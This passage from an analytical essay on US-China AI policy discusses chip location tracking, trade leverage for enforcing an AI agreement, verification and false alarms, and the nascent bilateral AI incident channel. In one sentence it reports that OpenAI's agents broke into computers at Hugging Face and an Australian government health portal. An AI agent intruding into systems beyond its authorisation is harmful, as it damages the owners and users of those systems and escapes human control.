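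The method reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what the chip is computing. But a Chinese buyer can't easily confirm that the chip's built-in software reveals only its location. An American company wrote the software, under an American law passed to keep chips out of China. The buyer may also worry that a later update could add a shutdown command.

The Chip Security Act has come close to passing. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version that requires chipmakers to report credible signs of diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By 11 November the Senate's annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The administration had given lawmakers comments on the measures but not endorsed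 them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leading lawmaker to approve including the three bills in the final defence package. Eastland attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the talks. Both chambers still have to pass the package and the president has to sign it, so as of early December none of the three bills is law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package will probably pass.

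In this version, the Commerce Department would have to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. Nvidia and other companies had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia has since said it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run software that can show American auditors where its processors are. Nvidia therefore has little basis left for arguing that tracking can't be done.

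As Eastland describes it, the bill applies to exports. A data centre in Texas could train the world's largest model without a location check, while a much smaller data centre in Malaysia would need one. This makes sense for catching smugglers, but it gives Beijing good grounds for calling the checks a tool of rivalry. If China's own chips and the older Nvidia chips already in China have no such checks, the system would provide the least information about China, where outsiders would find compliance hardest to confirm.

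Designers could reduce the objection by putting identical safeguards in chips sold everywhere, including in the United States, and letting Chinese engineers inspect them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes an open-source processor that would sit beside the AI chip and monitor its use, so that rivals could examine the code. The two governments could also jointly run the servers that check chips' locations. None of this fits easily with an American enforcement programme, whose operators would want to keep some methods secret from China.

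### Could mutual leverage enforce an agreement?

The dependence that makes chip rules vulnerable in trade disputes could also help keep an AI agreement in force. Many international agreements are weak because members have no good way to punish a breach, but the United States and China already have one. Washington could delay chip or equipment licences if China exceeded an agreed training limit, and Beijing could delay yttrium licences if an American company exceeded the limit and Washington did nothing. Both could start small and increase the pressure without relying on an international court or military force.

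Belfield's proposed agreement, which offers chips as a reward for safe practices, works partly in this way. No researcher on the mineral side of the dispute is known to have proposed using yttrium or gallium licences to enforce AI safety rules. That idea is inferred here from the licences' effects in trade disputes, and it also resembles Williamson's exchange of hostages.

Both countries already use this leverage for many other purposes. If China had cut off yttrium over tariffs, it could not cut it off again over a secret training run. And if it delayed licences after an alleged AI breach, American officials might suspect that it was really acting over Taiwan or an approaching summit. An AI agreement would work better if the two governments promised in advance to use particular penalties only for breaches of that agreement. The record since 2023 gives little reason to think they would keep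 that promise in a crisis.

Penalties would also have to work quickly. A large cluster can train a model in a month or so, but a shortage of chipmaking materials takes months to reduce chip output and does not affect chips already running. The threat of a shortage can deter a country that plans years ahead, but a shortage can't stop a training run that has already begun.

American chips have also become a weaker incentive, because China has ordered few H200s and Eastland reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed ones. Threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment may be more effective.

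### Punishing a breach requires finding it

Leverage can punish a breach, but it cannot detect one. A threat deters only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is larger than what the country would gain by cheating. Take the illustrative gain of 10 and the threatened loss of 36 from the trade game described earlier:

minimum chance of detection = 10 ÷ 36 ≈ 28%

If the country expected to replace the other side's goods in five years, the penalty would fall to 14.7, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise to 68%. Better monitoring can therefore make up for shrinking dependence until the penalty falls below 10, at which point even certain detection would not deter cheating.

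Hiding a large cluster would be difficult but perhaps possible. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would hold 2.2% of the chips that CSIS projected China would have at the end of 2025. An inventory would need a margin of error smaller than that to show that those chips were missing, and it might not include smuggled chips.

Electricity use would give some warning. With servers and cooling, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts. An aluminium smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year uses about 800 megawatts, so a cluster beside it would raise power use there by about a sixth. Harithas's suggestion that China could hide clusters among smelters is therefore at least plausible, although the cooling equipment might be visible in satellite images. He also reports that China is already training models across several data centres, which would let a developer split a large run among smaller sites.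 Better algorithms may also need fewer chips, and then even a perfect count of chips would miss a dangerous run.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* accepts that many of the best technical methods are not ready, but argues that access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often take their place. Inspectors could compare the number of chips with purchase records, take samples of logs and ask operators to repeat part of a training run to show that their account is true. Satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers could help decide where to send inspectors. All this depends on the consent of the country under inspection. Mineral or chip licences might help secure that consent, but they cannot replace it.

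False alarms would be a problem as well. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of breaking the limit in any year. Monitors catch 80% of breaches, and they raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one:

chance that an alarm is real = (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a common problem with rare events. If each alarm led straight to a ban on mineral exports, most bans would punish a country that had kept its word. The two sides would need a way to check an alarm before using their leverage, which again means inspectors or at least a reliable channel for asking questions.

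China would want the same access to American data centres. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has also said that he and Xi both want regulation, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The two statements are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies, but that would rule out Chinese inspections of American data centres.

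### What the US-China AI dialogue has agreed

The two governments have begun to discuss a channel for questions and warnings. Their first exchange on AI took place around 20 September 2026, during trade consultations. Chinese state media called it candid, in-depth and constructive (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the two teams proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. It also describes deep mistrust and American accusations of AI theft.

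A few days later, at their Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement was part of an eight-point package that also included tariff cuts and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

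The next session was due on 27 November 2026, and officials were preparing it through the mechanism for trade talks, according to UDN. As of early December, no known report describes the session or confirms that it took place. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, also led the September exchange, so AI safety gets more attention from senior officials than it might on its own. But if the trade talks collapse in January, the AI dialogue could easily stop too, just when a warning channel would be most useful.

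The channel is still mostly a plan. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on, and probably employ technical staff to handle them. He said the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in either country. OpenAI's agents had already done something similar at the AI company Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal.

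Chinese commentators want more than a telephone line. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the questions that a reporting system would have to settle: which incidents count, how soon a government must report them, what it must share and what happens if it does not. It also argues that the two sides first need a common definition of "major risk". Enforceable consequences for missed reports would be the closest thing yet to a bilateral safety rule.

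Chip controls could modestly support such a channel. If an AI agent attacked a hospital from rented servers, customer records would help officials identify its operator. But a government may hide an incident that embarrasses it, and its rival would then need other evidence. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods if both sides protect the sensitive information they exchange. That may be hard to promise when each side suspects the other of stealing its models.

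Bessent said the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or which military operations count. The understanding is still some evidence that rivalry does not rule out safety talks, because Beijing went ahead even though Washington's new limits on remote access took effect the same day.

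So far, the dialogue suits a world where alignment is fairly easy. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, who follows the talks at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Neither government has publicly offered to give the other a list of its large clusters or to let it visit one.
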